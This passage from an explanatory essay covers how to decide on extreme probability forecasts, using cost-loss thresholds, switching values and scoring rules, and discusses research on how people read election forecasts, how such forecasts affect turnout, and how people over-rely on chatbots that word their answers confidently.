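In the invented example, the audit justified only about 95% confidence, not the 99.5% forecast. Whether that gap matters depends on what someone plans to do with the forecast. Someone who is just curious about the vote can ignore the gap, but a company that would lose a fortune if the government fell may need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

### When 99% and 99.9% lead to different choices

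Suppose the company would lose $300 million if the government fell, and can protect itself completely for $1 million. If the government has a 99% chance of surviving, the expected loss without protection is $3 million (1% of $300 million), so protection is worth buying. If the chance of survival is 99.9%, the expected loss is $0.3 million, and protection costs more than it saves.

The general rule is to protect when

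probability of harm × loss > cost of protection,

which is the same as protecting when the probability of harm is greater than cost ÷ loss. In weather forecasting this is the cost-loss rule, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain with examples such as evacuating a city before a hurricane. For the company, cost ÷ loss is 1/300, or 0.33%. If protection would prevent only half the loss, the company should count only that half, and the threshold doubles to 0.67%.

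| Cost of avoiding a $300 million loss | Protect if the risk is above | Survival forecast 90% | Survival forecast 99% | Survival forecast 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 0.03% | Protect | Protect | Protect |
| $1 million | 0.33% | Protect | Protect | Don't |
| $10 million | 3.3% | Protect | Don't | Don't |
| $60 million | 20% | Don't | Don't | Don't |

In the top and bottom rows, the company would make the same choice at 90% as at 99.9%, so it doesn't need to debate which figure is right. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is worth debating only in the second row.

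The rule needs a probability, and a "yes" or "no" is a poor substitute. Palmer and Richardson compared single yes-or-no forecasts with probability forecasts of days with more than 5 mm of rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. For people whose protection was very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss, a yes-or-no forecast was no better than knowing how often such rain usually falls. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of people.

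Protection against a 1% risk usually turns out to be unnecessary. A hundred such decisions would cost the company $100 million and prevent, on average, one loss of $300 million. That is a good bargain, but about 99 of the 100 payments will look wasted. Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore later warnings, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds this effect to the usual calculation.

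The rule also minimises only the average loss, so a company that a single large loss would bankrupt should be more cautious. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses over a month are lowest when the warning system gives false alarms on 8% of harmless days, but losses in an unusually bad month are lowest when it gives false alarms on 23%. In this example, moving from 8% to 23% lowers the threshold for acting from a 10% risk to about 3.5%, and raises the share of hazards caught from about 47% to 75%.

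### Acting on a number the audit could not support

The audit's 95% and the developer's 99.5% put the risk that the government will fall between 0.5% and 5%. The company can then work out the probability at which its decision would change and check whether it is within that range. British officials call this probability a switching value, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on it.

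If protection costs $1 million, the flip point is 0.33%, below the whole range, so the company should buy protection whether the auditor's figure or the developer's is closer to the truth. If protection costs $20 million, the flip point is 6.7%, above the whole range, and the company should not buy it. At $6 million, the flip point is 2%, and the company has to decide how much weight to give each figure. If it finds 0.5% and 5% equally credible, it should use their average, 2.75%, which is above the flip point and justifies buying protection.

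This range is only a rough guide, because a record that supports 95% doesn't prove that the risk is below 5%. If the verdict was "untestable", the audit provides no range, so the company should start from the base rates of several comparison classes.

When the flip point falls inside the range, a step the company can reverse or postpone is often better than a final decision. Suppose it can pay $0.5 million to hold the $6 million price for two weeks, and by then it will know from the news whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%.

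| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never protect | $8.25 million |
| Protect now | $6 million |
| Pay to wait, then protect only if the risk is 5% | $4.25 million |

Waiting is cheapest here because half the time the company will learn that it doesn't need protection. But waiting would be a mistake if the government could fall before the company got the news.

People who act on a number immediately can also spread its errors. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that the Republicans' price on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50% and US government bond yields jumped slightly. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that traders were following the forecast. A trader who checked PredictIt to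 confirm the forecast would probably have seen a price raised by the same error.

### How people read a chance of winning

Many people draw the wrong conclusions from a correct probability. Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the expected vote share, some the equivalent chance of winning, and some both. These are the average answers when the candidate was furthest ahead.

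| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, yet they put the chance of winning well below 87%. Some confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% estimated the vote share at almost the same number. Across all the groups, 38% gave the same number for both.

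Showing only the vote share would mislead people in the other direction, because they tend to underestimate the leader's chance of winning. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes an experiment during the 2016 campaign. People told that Clinton was likely to get 53% of the vote guessed that she had a 62% chance of winning, while FiveThirtyEight's forecast at the time was 85%. *High Chances and Close Margins* reports the same pattern across five studies.

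The wording can also affect how people judge a forecast afterwards. A 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain are the same forecast, but across seven experiments in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, people preferred whichever version named the outcome that happened. Naming both outcomes in a report should reduce this bias.

### Do confident forecasts keep voters at home?

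Westwood and colleagues also tested whether extreme forecasts discourage voting. In their game, 1,171 people belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote, which they were told would improve their team's chances. They gained or lost $2 depending on whether their team won. Compared with an even race, turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower when one team had a 70% chance of winning and 6.9 points lower when it had a 90% chance. Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so an effect of that size on her supporters could have changed the results there.

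Nate Silver attacked the paper, saying that the experiments found people underconfident when they saw probabilities. Gelman wrote in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) that he could find no evidence of this. But the table above supports part of Silver's point, because people who saw 87% gave an average of 69.9%. This doesn't refute the paper, since the same people exaggerated the winning margin, and a voter who expects a landslide may stay at home.

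Other evidence on turnout is mixed. Oleg Urminsky, one of the researchers behind the 2016 experiment, found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. Westwood's team replied that 93% of their own respondents said they would vote, so questions about intentions can hardly detect an effect. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed people polls before the 2010 and 2014 elections for governor. The polls changed beliefs about how close the race was but had little or no effect on turnout. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, ran a telephone experiment in seven states and found that people voted more often after hearing that contests of a certain kind had been decided by few votes.

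Neither field experiment tested a published chance of winning, and the game that did test one left out campaigning, news coverage and civic duty. So a 99% forecast could plausibly keep some people from voting, but Gelman himself concluded "I just don't know," and nobody has shown that such a forecast has changed an election.

### Trust in displays and in confident wording

A forecaster also needs people to keep using good forecasts after a miss. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 498 people each went through ten simulated presidential elections. The favourite lost two of the ten. After each election, participants chose which forecasting website to use for the next one. The websites differed only in how they displayed the forecast.

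In the first experiment, 44% ended up choosing a short text such as "wins 85 in 100 outcomes", 37% chose a chart with 100 dots, each standing for one possible result, and 18% chose a chart of ranges. In later comparisons, 66% chose the dots over an animation of falling balls, and 56% chose the text over the dots. But participants rated the websites' trustworthiness about equally, and the experiments measured trust rather than understanding.

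Participants trusted a website more after a correct forecast and, less consistently, when it favoured their own candidate. A single result is very weak evidence about a forecaster, so this trust was partly misplaced. The highest probability in these experiments was 94%, so they don't show how people would react if a 99% forecast failed.

Turnout in these simulations rose with the chosen candidate's chance of winning, which seems to contradict Westwood and colleagues. The payments explain much of the difference. Voting left a participant one coin better off if the candidate won and one coin worse off if the candidate lost, so participants had a financial incentive to vote for likely winners.

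Chatbots often express confidence in words, and people respond to these as well as to numbers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". When the models expressed near certainty in English, GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time and the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.1, was wrong 38% of the time.

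The researchers then showed the openings of AI answers to difficult geography questions to 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs. Participants could rely on the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying the English figure by GPT-4o's error rate gives a 7% chance that someone will rely on a confident answer that is wrong.

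That product combines error rates on exam questions with people's behaviour on geography questions, and the models are now old. Relying on an answer with an 11% chance of error is also sometimes reasonable. By the cost-loss rule, looking it up is worthwhile only if the effort is less than 11% as bad as the harm from a wrong answer. The study is better evidence that confident wording persuades people than that they trust it too much.

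### Reporting a 99% forecast

Natalie Jackson, who made HuffPost's 98% forecast for Clinton, later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such probabilities to the public is "at best a disservice". Her main reasons were that forecasters can't measure all the error in polls and that most readers lack the training to interpret the result. Journalists who still want to report a 99% forecast can reduce the second problem by giving the odds of the other outcome and the forecaster's record. For a forecast about the vote on 12 March, they could write:

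An AI forecaster gives the government a 99% chance of winning the vote on 12 March, which leaves a 1 in 100 chance that it will not win.

If the record is public, the next sentence could be:

The system gave at least 99% to 120 earlier events, and 118 of them happened. That record supports a success rate of about 95%.

If it isn't, they could write:

> The developer has not published the system's past forecasts, so outsiders cannot check how often its 99% forecasts come true.

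Rounding the number or replacing it with "very likely" loses information. For example, 99% rounded to the nearest five points becomes 100%. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends keeping the precise figure and stating how easily new evidence could change it. After a miss, the updated record is more useful to readers than a reminder that the chance was never zero. Kalshi responded to the Wisconsin primary with such a reminder.

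### What officials, buyers and developers can do

An official who receives a 99.5% forecast that a government will survive should ask what evidence would change the forecast enough to change their decision. If they would choose differently at a 2% risk of the government falling, the evidence must raise the risk from 0.5% to 2%. It would have to be about four times as likely to appear if the government is going to fall as if it isn't. A public threat by several of its own legislators might be enough.

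Asking the same question could have revealed a weakness in Jackson's forecast, which rose from 84% in early October 2016 to 98% on election day even though some polls showed the race getting closer. Jackson explains that the probability rose mainly because fewer days remained. An official who learned this in October would have known that a later 98% didn't necessarily reflect better news for Clinton.

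Buyers should pay for forecasts according to a proper score over many questions that the buyer chooses and the developer must answer. The Brier score is a natural choice for a service with many different customers. Suppose each customer would lose $1 if an event happened, and their costs of protection are spread evenly from $0 to $1. Customers who act on a forecast of *p* buy protection if it costs less than *p*. If the event doesn't happen, they have wasted that money, which averages *p*²/2 over all customers. If it does happen, the customers who didn't buy protection lose more than it would have cost them, and the difference averages (1 − *p*)²/2 over all customers. Both amounts are half the Brier score. Palmer and Richardson describe the same link between the Brier score and the average value of forecasts.

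The company that can avoid a $300 million loss for $1 million has a flip point of about 0.33%, far below the average customer's. If customers' flip points were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only 1% of customers would have one below 1%, so a good Brier score is weak evidence that the service will help this company.

A contract that pays a developer for forecasts should use the log score instead of the Brier score. Suppose the contract deducts $1,000 for each point of loss. A developer who believes 99% but reports 99.9% expects to lose an extra 8 cents under the Brier score and $14 under the log score. Deductions under the log score have no upper limit, so the contract can forbid forecasts above 99.9% or below 0.1%, which caps the deduction for any one question at about $6,900.

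Developers can help by publishing separate results for forecasts above 95%, 99% and 99.9%, and for the matching ranges near zero. For each range, they should report the number of forecasts, withdrawals, separate events and misses, and identify which forecasts were live and which came from backtests. If the record supports only 95% when the system gives 99.5%, the developer can display both figures, so that customers who would decide differently at 95% than at 99.5% know to investigate further.
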